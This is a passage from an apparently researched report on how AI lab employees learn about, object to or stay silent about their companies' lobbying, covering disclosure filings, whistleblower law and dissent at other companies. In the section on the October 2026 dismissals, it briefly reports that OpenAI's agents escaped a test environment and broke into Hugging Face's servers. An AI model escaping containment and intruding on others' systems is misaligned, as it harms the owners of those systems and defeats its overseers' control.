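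Gifts to 501(c)(4) groups are the hardest to trace. Anthropic's staff could read about its first gift to Public First Action because the company announced it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and groups with undisclosed donors before the 2026 midterms. The center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, names OpenAI and Brockman among the donors. OpenAI has denied donating to super PACs, but its denial does not cover 501(c)(4) groups. Because the $180 million combines gifts to both kinds of group, an employee could not tell from it whether the center's account contradicts OpenAI's.

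Companies generally have to join the EU's transparency register before they can meet European commissioners and other senior officials. The Commission discloses its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, normally within two weeks, so an employee may hear about a meeting in Brussels sooner than one in Washington. Anyone can request the letters and papers that companies send to the Commission, but the US Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, where companies send much of their draft wording.

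### What one Anthropic report shows

Anthropic submitted its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June on July 20, 2026, the last day allowed and 110 days after the period began. Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying in that period, according to Quartz (2026). The report lists seven lobbyists and contacts with both chambers of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. It also names 12 numbered bills, along with the annual defence bill and the federal budget.

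One of the 12 was the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large employers to report layoffs linked to AI. An Anthropic economist who studies jobs could learn from the filing that the company had lobbied on this bill, but not whether it wanted Congress to pass, weaken or drop it. Anthropic put the bill under labour issues with two others and listed five lobbyists for the whole group, so the filing doesn't show which of them worked on this bill. The spending total covers every topic, from health care to export controls.

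The economist could try to infer the missing position from Anthropic's public statements. For example, Anthropic has publicly favoured strict controls on chip exports, so it probably supported at least some of the export bills on its list. But this assumes that the lobbyists asked for what the company says in public, and a sceptical employee would want to check that.

The Act calls for companies to list bill numbers "to the maximum extent practicable", and they interpret this differently. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for October to December 2025 lists $890,000 in spending and four lobbyists but no bills. It gives broad topics, such as "artificial intelligence", cybersecurity and copyright. During those months, supporters of preemption were trying to attach it to the defence bill. OpenAI's staff could not tell from the report whether their company had taken part. According to Axios, OpenAI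 listed much the same topics the following quarter.

Knowing what a company lobbied on, but not what position it took, can also mislead employees. Gold reported in October 2026 that AI labs were lobbying on antitrust, the law against anticompetitive conduct. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked for an exemption that would let them slow down development together. Someone who saw only the word "antitrust" might assume that the labs were trying to escape an investigation. A safety researcher might strongly support the exemption, or share the administration's suspicion that it would protect the largest companies from competition.

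Employees do have one advantage over the public. They can look up one of the lobbyists in the company directory and ask.

### What companies tell their staff

Large technology companies hold all-hands meetings, where executives brief the whole staff and take questions, and run internal message boards or chat services such as Slack. Outsiders mostly hear about these through leaks. Dramatic meetings are more likely to leak than routine ones, so leaks are a poor guide to how often policy staff brief researchers.

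In January 2021, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was unusually frank with employees about why the company's political action committee mattered. According to a transcript published by CNBC, he said its cheques were not large but got Microsoft invited to politicians' events and retreats. Employees fund the committee, so they had a particular reason to ask.

Google executives have explained at least one major policy change after making it. The *Guardian* reported that Kent Walker, the company's chief legal officer, used an all-hands meeting to defend the 2025 removal of the ban on weapons work after Google had published its new principles. Google had cut its all-hands meetings from weekly to monthly in 2019, partly because of leaks. When Mark Zuckerberg talked to Meta staff in January 2025 about working with the new Trump administration, the company had decided to skip questions that it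 thought would be unproductive if the answers leaked.

Anthropic's chief executive speaks to staff about politics fairly regularly. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that he addressed the company every two weeks, with a document of a few pages that might cover models, the industry or geopolitics. In a July 2025 Slack message obtained by *WIRED*, he also told staff why Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states despite his misgivings. When Brockman talked to OpenAI's staff about a second gift to Leading the Future, the first was already public.

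In these examples, executives talked about broad strategy or defended a decision. An employee hoping to influence a letter on a particular bill would need to see a draft, or at least hear the proposed position, before the company sent it. A chief executive's talk about geopolitics may make staff feel well informed without giving them a chance to influence the letter. Questions at a large meeting may not help much either. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns because they feared for their reputations.

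### Structural secrecy

Employees may know little about their company's lobbying even if nobody is hiding it. Vaughan developed the idea of structural secrecy in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster. The shuttle broke apart shortly after its January launch, killing its crew of seven, after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in one of its booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch at such a low temperature. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice. The senior officials who approved the launch never heard about the dispute.

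Vaughan concluded from NASA's records and her own interviews that the managers had mostly followed the reporting rules as they understood them, although it had looked as if they hid the problem from their superiors. They thought they had settled it at their level and so did not have to report it. In reviews before earlier flights, too, each level had summarized the evidence for the level above, and some of the doubt about the seals was lost at each step. People outside a specialty also found its documents hard to interpret, even when they had access to them.

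Details of a lab's lobbying could fail to reach its staff in much the same way. Suppose a lobbyist spends an hour with a Senate aide on the definition of a "serious incident". The head of policy might receive a paragraph about it and the chief executive a sentence. At the next all-hands meeting, the staff might hear that talks on the bill are going well. A researcher could have explained that the new definition leaves out the most worrying failures, but nobody who would have noticed the omission saw the definition.

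NASA's shuttle officials needed the missing information to do their jobs, but a researcher at an AI lab usually has no formal part in deciding how the company lobbies. The lab may therefore see nothing wrong with researchers not knowing about its lobbying. Their not knowing becomes a problem if the lab relies on its staff to keep it to its mission, as OpenAI did when it employed a head of mission alignment.

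Employees can find out even less about political activity that goes through trade associations or personal donations. An association's staff may agree on an amendment without telling each member, and an executive can give to a super PAC without telling the company's policy team. In those cases, even the company's lobbyists may have little to tell colleagues who ask.

Companies do sometimes conceal things, so structural secrecy should not be used to excuse every gap in what staff know. It would be a poor explanation if executives answered a direct question falsely, or if they closed a policy channel just after staff began to object to what they read there. A company that limits access because of leaks is an intermediate case, since it has chosen to tell staff less but not necessarily to hide its lobbying.

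### OpenAI's economic research team

OpenAI's economists encountered a possible conflict between research and advocacy in their own work. Until October 2024, their team was part of AGI Readiness, a group that studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for advanced AI. OpenAI then disbanded the group and moved the economists under its new chief economist (Fortune, 2024).

Tom Cunningham, one of the economists, left in September 2025. His farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Four people told *WIRED* that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from the team. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's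 scope, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, also responded in a memo to staff. He argued that OpenAI should be willing to discuss hard subjects, but that it also had to take responsibility for the outcomes because it puts AI into the world. This is a reasonable argument for working on solutions as well as measuring harm, but it doesn't explain why a company would hold back a finding about the harm, if it did.

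Landymore's *Closed Book* treats the episode as censorship, which goes further than the evidence. The accusation rests on four anonymous accounts and the reported parts of Cunningham's message. OpenAI's reply could also be true, since a team with a broader scope may do more work that helps the company argue its case. A list of the studies the team finished, the ones OpenAI published and the reasons for any delay would help settle the matter.

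If OpenAI did hold research back, that would not be political conduct unless the company was trying to influence policy. If it was, the withholding would resemble the "information management" that Wei and colleagues list as a channel of industry influence. The economists were unusually well placed to notice any withholding because decisions about publication affected their own papers. An engineer elsewhere in the company would have had to learn of it from Cunningham's message or from *WIRED*'s article in December.

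### Whether staff know how to raise a concern

There is little survey evidence on what lab employees know about their company's politics, but there is some evidence on whether they know how to report a concern. *AI Companies*, a campaign page by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, draws on interviews with current and former workers at leading labs, a "large share" of whom did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. One person who answered AIWI's anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and a former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on how to report.

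AIWI does not give the number of people it interviewed or a percentage for each company. People who talk to a whistleblower group may also be more worried than their colleagues. In 2026 AIWI opened a second anonymous survey, developed with Coventry University, to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. It covers what concerns people might raise and what stops them. AIWI plans to publish a report, but respondents do not have to name their employer and AIWI does not intend to compare companies.

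The companies' own efforts to inform staff are also hard to see. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave all eight developers it assessed a zero for training staff in how to report concerns. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, looked for regular, role-specific training. The zeros may partly reflect how little the companies publish. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reported that Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025 but planned to share more. Anthropic has since released one, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after a dispute over its restrictive exit agreements.

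Some of these policies could in principle cover politics. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of the companies, lists gaps between public claims and internal practice among the concerns staff might report. OpenAI's policy, revised in January, covers concerns about AI safety, the law and the company's own policies (OpenAI, 2026). An employee might use it to report secret lobbying that broke OpenAI's later promise to argue for safety standards in its own name. But they would first have to find out about the lobbying, and OpenAI would have to agree that its public promise counts as a company policy.

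### Learning from the press

Employees often learn about their company's political conduct from the news, because journalists read lobbying reports as soon as they appear and also obtain documents that companies don't have to publish. *Time* published OpenAI's 2022 paper on the EU AI Act about nine months after the company sent it, and days after the European Parliament approved its version of the law. An OpenAI researcher who first read the paper in *Time* could still object, but only after that vote.

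Critics outside the company can also determine when its staff find out. Nathan Calvin received OpenAI's subpoena while California was still considering SB 53, but wrote about it only after Newsom signed the bill. Joshua Achiam's public objection could still influence how OpenAI treated its critics, but came too late to affect the debate on SB 53.

Open lobbying gives staff more time to object. Kwon's letter against SB 1047 became public in August 2024, more than a month before Newsom's veto, so OpenAI employees who disagreed could say so while the outcome was uncertain. Those who relied on California's lobbying reports would have had to wait much longer, because the report for July to September was not due until October 31, a month after the veto.

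## What makes employees speak up, keep silent or leave?

Employees who learn about their company's lobbying in time to object may still stay silent or resign. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the best-known account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about customers, party members and citizens as well as employees.

### When a threat to leave carries weight

Hirschman called leaving an organization "exit" and trying to change it instead "voice". Economists had mostly relied on exit, reasoning that a firm that gets worse loses customers and has to improve. Hirschman came to doubt this in Nigeria, where the state railway went on performing badly even though trucks were taking its business. The railway could fall back on public money, so its managers had little reason to worry about lost revenue. The customers who switched to trucks were also the ones who would have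 complained most if they had stayed. Hirschman saw the same risk in public schools, because the parents who care most about quality are often the first to move their children to private ones.

Easy exit can therefore weaken voice by removing the people most likely to speak up. But managers have little reason to listen to someone who can't leave. Voice works best when members could leave, the organization would suffer if they did, and an attachment to it, which Hirschman called loyalty, holds them back for a while. A loyal member tries harder to put things right before leaving, so managers should take a loyal member's threat to leave as a serious warning. Some managers are glad to lose their critics, though. Hirschman noted that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged political opponents to go into exile.

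Resigning also can't protect people from an organization whose decisions affect everyone. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it. Hirschman thought such people may stay too long, telling themselves that things would be worse without them. His example was officials under President Lyndon Johnson who opposed the Vietnam War. They argued against it in private meetings, where colleagues came to expect their objections and could discount them, but they did not resign in public protest. A safety researcher who thinks advanced AI endangers everyone is in a similar position, since quitting a lab does not reduce their own exposure to the risk.

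### Why people keep quiet

Hirschman said less about people who neither object nor leave. *Organizational Silence* (2000), a theoretical paper by the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, argues that silence often spreads through a whole workforce. It begins with managers who fear criticism and who assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. These managers keep decisions to themselves and give employees few ways to raise criticism. Employees then compare experiences, conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous, and pass that belief on to new colleagues.

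In 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees in consulting, finance, media and similar industries. Of these, 85% recalled at least one important concern they had not felt able to raise with their boss. Their most common fear was being seen as troublemakers. The sample was small, and the 85% is the share of people who had ever kept quiet, not the share of concerns that went unspoken.

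James Detert and Amy Edmondson found that people may keep quiet even when their current boss has done nothing to frighten them. *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011) reports four studies, beginning with interviews with about 190 employees of a large high-technology company. In an earlier article on that company, Detert and Edmondson had reported that roughly half the employees did not feel safe speaking up. Many were following rules that nobody had stated:

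- don't criticize something the boss may have helped to create;
- don't speak without solid data or a solution;
- don't go over the boss's head;
- don't embarrass the boss in public;
- expect your career to suffer if you speak up.

In later surveys of people from many organizations, those who held these beliefs more strongly reported more silence, even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for other influences, such as how openly managers behaved. The surveys relied on self-reports, so they can't establish that the beliefs caused the silence.

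These rules would especially discourage questions about lobbying. An engineer whose only evidence is a quarterly report listing "artificial intelligence" as a topic does not have solid data. Another department handles lobbying, so the engineer's boss probably can't change it, and the obvious alternative is to challenge an executive at an all-hands meeting.

AI researchers can nevertheless seem unusually outspoken. In September 2026 Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). This is compatible with the study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves in meetings, because people who post are easier to count than people who keep quiet.

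Staff may also have learned that speaking up achieves little. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at technology companies in which executives lose interest in a team that works on risks and gradually cut its funding. Some members go public, and the company then breaks up the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. An employee who has watched this happen might reasonably prefer to look for another job than speak up.

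### Scarce researchers and everyone else

The best AI researchers have the kind of exit option that, in Hirschman's account, makes managers listen. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that very few people can do their work and that competition for them in 2025 drove the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to put safety first and embrace regulation to keep such people. A person close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates. Both sources were anonymous, and the second may have wanted to pressure the company, but they agree that executives cannot ignore their top scientists.

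OpenAI's staff had already shown how strong this threat can be. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, and hundreds of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. He was back within days (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*). The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire them all. But the employees restored a chief executive whom the board had accused of not being "consistently candid", and many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Employees can use their bargaining power for any goal, including ones unrelated to the charter.

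The same job offers can remove a lab's critics. Former OpenAI employees with safety concerns founded Anthropic, and others have since moved there. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one former employee's estimate, and OpenAI could hire replacements. If it is about right, the group most likely to object to OpenAI's lobbying had lost nearly half its members just as the company publicly opposed SB 1047. These departures may matter less for the industry as a whole, since a researcher who moves to Anthropic can still influence Anthropic's politics.

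Equity discourages employees from both objecting and leaving. AI labs pay much of their staff's compensation in shares or similar units that vest (become the employee's property) over several years. Suppose a researcher at an invented lab, Tarn, has $3 million in unvested equity and thinks that criticizing Tarn's donations carries a 10% risk of dismissal. The expected loss is $300,000. If a rival would replace 90% of the equity, the expected loss falls to $30,000. Curi reports that top researchers can often negotiate favourable vesting terms, which reduces the expected loss further. Vested shares still give their owner a reason to want the company to do well, and perhaps to hope that costly legislation fails.

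Belief in the mission may make a researcher feel obliged to object, as Achiam did over the subpoenas. It may also persuade someone that a public dispute would hurt the most careful lab and help a worse one. That reason for staying silent is sincere, but it resembles the reasoning that Hirschman thought had kept Johnson's officials in their posts too long.

Few other employees have as much power as the top researchers. Policy staff know best what the company asks legislators for, but their job is to argue for its position, and a lobbyist who publicly disagrees with a client has a hard time finding another. Some can move to a nonprofit. Fortune reported that Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024, told readers of his newsletter that the company's limits on what he could publish had become increasingly restrictive. He expected warnings about AI to carry more weight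 from outside the industry, because people often dismiss the industry's own warnings as hype. Support and office staff usually have less equity to lose, but the company can replace them more easily. Employees of any rank who are dismissed while on an H-1B work visa generally have only 60 days to find a new sponsor or make other arrangements to stay in the United States.

Contract workers have the weakest position. Legally, they may not work for the lab, so they have no equity, often no access to its internal channels and little say over its politics. *WIRED* reported in September 2025 that the contractor GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who evaluated and improved Google's AI products, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some of the workers suspected retaliation. Google said they were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, not of Google's parent company. Whatever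 the reason for the layoffs, Google did not have to negotiate with these workers as it would have with a leading researcher.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

People who resign can criticize their former employer, and they often know more about it than any outside critic. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit paperwork to prevent such criticism. On May 17, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. The ban was general, so it would have covered criticism of OpenAI's lobbying as well as its safety work.

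Someone who refused to sign could lose vested equity. Employees who leave a company normally give up only unvested shares, so OpenAI was threatening to cancel pay that people had already earned. For many, this equity was most of what they owned. In two cases that *Vox* examined, the employee had seven days to decide. OpenAI's documents also allowed it to exclude former staff from the equity sales it organized, which were the main way to turn equity in a private company into cash.

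*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake.

OpenAI backed down within a week of the first report. On May 18 Altman wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. *Vox* then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity. His signature makes him responsible for the clause, even if he had not read it. On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and released them from the promise not to criticize it, except where the promise was mutual. It also removed the clause from its standard exit papers.

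The change soon affected the debate on SB 1047. That August, Kokotajlo and another former researcher, William Saunders, wrote to Senator Wiener that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith", Fortune reported. Kokotajlo had risked a great deal of money to keep his right to say this. Three months earlier, former colleagues who had signed the agreement could not have safely joined him.

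OpenAI's withdrawal of the terms is a clear case of recoupling, because the company removed a practice that conflicted with its professed openness. But it is weak evidence that internal dissent works, because OpenAI acted after a journalist had published the terms and in the same weeks as several prominent resignations. Nothing public shows that private complaints would have been enough.

### The dismissals of October 2026

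On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang was a programme manager.

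OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. On October 9 it denied that safety concerns or speaking out had played any part. It added that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI also praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas.

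The researchers had published a joint letter the day before. They denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. Their individual accounts differ from one another as well as from OpenAI's:

| | What they have said about their dismissal |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. |
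| Wang | OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting, and says she later asked for its removal but the IT staff did not complete the request. |
| Balesni | He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. |

The researchers also wrote in the letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

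OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. It is also unclear whether other employees did similar things and kept their jobs. A company has good reasons to control information about the security of its models, and it may be unable to describe a breach without making it worse. But an employer that wanted to remove critics could find a confidentiality rule that they had broken. All three had posted about AI risk in the weeks before they lost their jobs. That timing is consistent with retaliation, but the posts also show that OpenAI had tolerated considerable public criticism from them.

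None of the three accounts mentions lobbying or donations, so the case is not evidence of how OpenAI treats people who object to its politics, though it may still affect whether they object. The researchers wrote that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals was "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". If Morrison and Milliken are right, colleagues who don't know the reason for the dismissals will talk to each other and guess, and many will settle on the explanation that gives them more reason to be careful. OpenAI could reduce that effect by telling staff which rule the three had broken, even if it kept the details private.

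### What the law protects

An employee who objects to a company's lobbying has some legal protection, but little of it comes from whistleblower law. The table summarizes the rules that matter most for the large labs.

| Law | Who is covered | What is protected | Does it cover an objection to lawful lobbying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or of a violation of SB 53 | No |
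| General whistleblower law (California) | Employees in any job | Reports of suspected violations of law to the government or to supervisors | No |
| Political-activity law (California) | Employees in any job | Political activity without control or threats from the employer | Possibly, if the employee is campaigning for a bill or candidate |
| National Labor Relations Act (federal) | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors, managers or independent contractors | Acting together over pay and working conditions | Only if the objection concerns such conditions |
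| Whistleblower Directive and AI Act (EU) | Current and former staff, contractors and job applicants | Reports of breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | No |

SB 53's whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026. Covered employees, a group that generally excludes lobbyists, can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with authority to deal with the problem. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had independent, legitimate reasons. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage in a single incident. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell,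 2025), late amendments also narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include newspapers or outside evaluators such as METR, so a safety researcher who takes a concern to either cannot rely on the law for protection.

California's rules on political activity are older and broader. Since 1937 the state's Labor Code has barred employers from controlling their employees' political activities or threatening to dismiss them over politics. In 1979 the California Supreme Court held that this protection covers support for a cause as well as for a party or candidate. An OpenAI engineer should therefore be free to donate to a candidate whom Leading the Future opposes, or to campaign for a safety bill after work. It is less clear how far the law protects an employee who publicly attacks the company's position on a bill. The law also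 gives employees no general permission to disclose confidential documents. Microsoft is based in Washington State, so most of its American staff cannot rely on California's rules.

Federal labour law protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, with or without a union. This protection can extend to political activity. In 1978 the US Supreme Court upheld the right of factory workers to distribute a newsletter that criticized a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. AI workers who campaigned together for whistleblower protection might well qualify, because whistleblower protection affects them as employees. They would have a weaker case if they campaigned for tests that protect the public from dangerous models.

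Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It also covers reports of acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of EU rules. That phrase concerns getting around existing rules, so it does not cover a company's lobbying of legislators to change them, even if the change would weaken safety.

Congress is considering a broader standard. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on May 15, 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues note that most state laws, apart from New York's, protect only reports of legal violations. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection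 Act*, their analysis of the bill, that it could still fail to protect outside evaluators under contract and employees who report breaches of state AI laws.

Twenty-two groups wrote to the responsible Senate committee in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* shows that the bill was still in committee in July 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to POGO, the House passed its version of the defence bill in July, but the Senate's 50 to 46 vote in favour of taking up its own version fell short of the number needed, so the Senate had not debated the bill on the floor by mid-September.

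Even the federal bill would probably not protect someone who reported lawful lobbying. Whistleblower laws generally cover only reports of a violation or a danger, and asking legislators to reject a bill is a constitutional right. An employee could argue that defeating a safety law creates a danger, but the harm would be too indirect to be "specific", because it would depend on how legislators voted, how developers behaved without the law and whether an accident followed. A conflict with the company's charter would not help either, unless the lobbying broke a legal duty created by the charter.

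California's general whistleblower rule protects employees who report political conduct they suspect is illegal. It would protect an employee in Tarn's California office who told the Federal Election Commission that Tarn had secretly coordinated a super PAC's advertisements with a candidate. It would not apply if she told the commission only that Tarn had lawfully paid for advertisements against a bill that Tarn's charter seemed to support.

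## How often has employee dissent changed companies' conduct outside AI?

Nobody knows how often employee dissent succeeds. Reporters cover walkouts and open letters at famous companies, but an objection that a manager turns down in a meeting usually leaves no public record. Studies that followed one organization for years, or one practice across hundreds of companies, provide better evidence, but few of them concern lobbying.

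### A budgeting ritual that became real

Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes how insiders closed a gap between policy and practice at a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency had formally adopted a method of dividing its budget by explicit rules and calculations. Its senior officials did not believe in the method and went on dividing the money by their own judgement. Staff did the calculations anyway, so the agency appeared to follow its policy.

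To keep up this appearance, the agency hired specialists who could do the calculations. The specialists thought the agency should actually use the method, and they clashed with the older officials. As more specialists joined and rose to senior posts, the agency began to divide its budget the way it had long claimed to in its policy.

The specialists succeeded by moving into the jobs that controlled the budget. AI labs also hire people who believe in their charters, but safety researchers are usually promoted within research, not into government affairs. The agency's specialists also had a written policy to apply, and most labs have no such policy on lobbying. The process could run in reverse if a growing lab mostly hired people who cared less about the charter than its founders did. Tilcsik studied only one agency, so we can't tell from his work how common such recoupling is.

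### Health benefits for same-sex partners

In 1990 no major US corporation provided health insurance for the partners of its gay and lesbian employees. By early 2004, more than 200 of the Fortune 500 did. *Working It Out*, a study of Fortune 1000 companies, found that most of the companies that adopted these benefits did so only after pressure from groups of their own employees.

A later study, *Adoption of Same-Sex Partner Health Benefits by Corporations*, found that Fortune 500 companies with a gay and lesbian employee group adopted the benefits faster. These groups made less difference where a few local advocacy organizations held most of the resources. Employee groups may form more easily at companies that already sympathize with them, in which case the company's culture explains some of the difference.

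In *The Nixon-in-China Effect* (2008), the management scholars Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford tracked how the benefits spread among Fortune 500 companies from 1990 to 2005. Employee activists won the benefits mainly at companies known for giving way to activists. Other companies tended to discount these early adoptions, but were more likely to follow once a company known for resisting activists had adopted the benefits. The title refers to President Richard Nixon, whose anti-communist record made his 1972 visit to China easier for conservatives to accept.

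If AI labs imitate each other in the same way, employees at Anthropic may find it easier to win their company's support for a safety law, but that support may not influence other labs much. An endorsement from Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code of practice, would be harder to win and might persuade more companies.

But partner benefits were a cheap concession. Companies reported that covering partners added less than 1% to their total benefits costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More Firms Offer Benefits to Gay Couples*. The benefits also helped companies recruit and didn't require them to give up any business. By contrast, a lab that stopped opposing mandatory audits might have to pay for audits every year.

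### Who exposes fraud

Employees who report problems outside the company can suffer serious consequences. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds that led to shareholder lawsuits between 1996 and 2004, all at US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought the problem to light.

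In 64 of the cases, the company itself revealed the problem, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152 cases, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, and auditors 10.5%.

Of the 27 employees who exposed a fraud, 10 concealed their identity. Among the 17 whose names became public, 14 said the company had fired them, forced them to quit or significantly changed their responsibilities. These figures probably understate the usual consequences of speaking out, because people who expected severe retaliation would have kept quiet.

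Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. This mostly matters in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the legal protections Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect. An AI lab employee who objects to lawful lobbying can expect no reward and, in most cases, no legal protection.

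Nobody knows how many employees noticed a fraud and said nothing, or quietly persuaded their managers to stop one, so the 17% is not a success rate. The study also shows that famous cases can mislead. The researchers credit the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* with exposing the energy company Enron's accounting fraud in 2001, though many people remember Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, as the person who did. The newspaper's reporting had started the scandal before her warning became public.

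### Corporate donations after January 6, 2021

Employees' influence on corporate politics is easiest to study after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. That day and night, 147 Republican members of Congress objected to counting some of Joe Biden's electoral votes. CNN then asked 280 large companies whose political action committees (PACs) had given to these members what they would do. Of the 123 that replied, 87 promised to pause all PAC donations and 36 promised to stop giving to the objectors.

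Li and DiSalvo (2022), in *Stakeholder activism can have a big influence on corporate political donations*, reported that companies whose employees leaned Democratic were more likely to choose the promise that singled out the objectors, even after controlling for the PAC's past giving and other influences. In the appendix to their full paper, *Can Stakeholders Mobilize Businesses for the Protection of Democracy?*, an average of 65% of employee donors at companies that made this promise were Democratic, compared with 51% to 54% at the others. The data can't show whether executives responded to complaints, anticipated them, or simply shared their employees' views.

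The specific promises lasted longer than the general ones. By the second quarter of 2021, companies that had paused all donations were as likely to fund objectors as companies that had promised nothing. The 36 companies whose promises applied specifically to objectors mostly held back through 2021. More of them gave to objectors in 2022, but usually to far fewer than other companies did. Li and DiSalvo found no systematic evidence that these companies had moved the money into less obvious channels, such as the objectors' secondary PACs.

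By about mid-2024, 212 of the 249 companies that had suspended donations to objectors had started giving again and 37 had kept their promise, according to the watchdog group CREW's *Corporations have given over $100 million to the Sedition Caucus*. CREW acknowledges that almost none of the companies had promised to stop forever, so resuming donations did not always break a promise.

A company can respond to dissent by changing what it says, changing what it does, or making a change that outlasts the controversy. The donation pauses show why it matters whether a change lasts, since someone who checked only in early 2021 would have counted nearly all of them as successes.

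### Microsoft's political action committee

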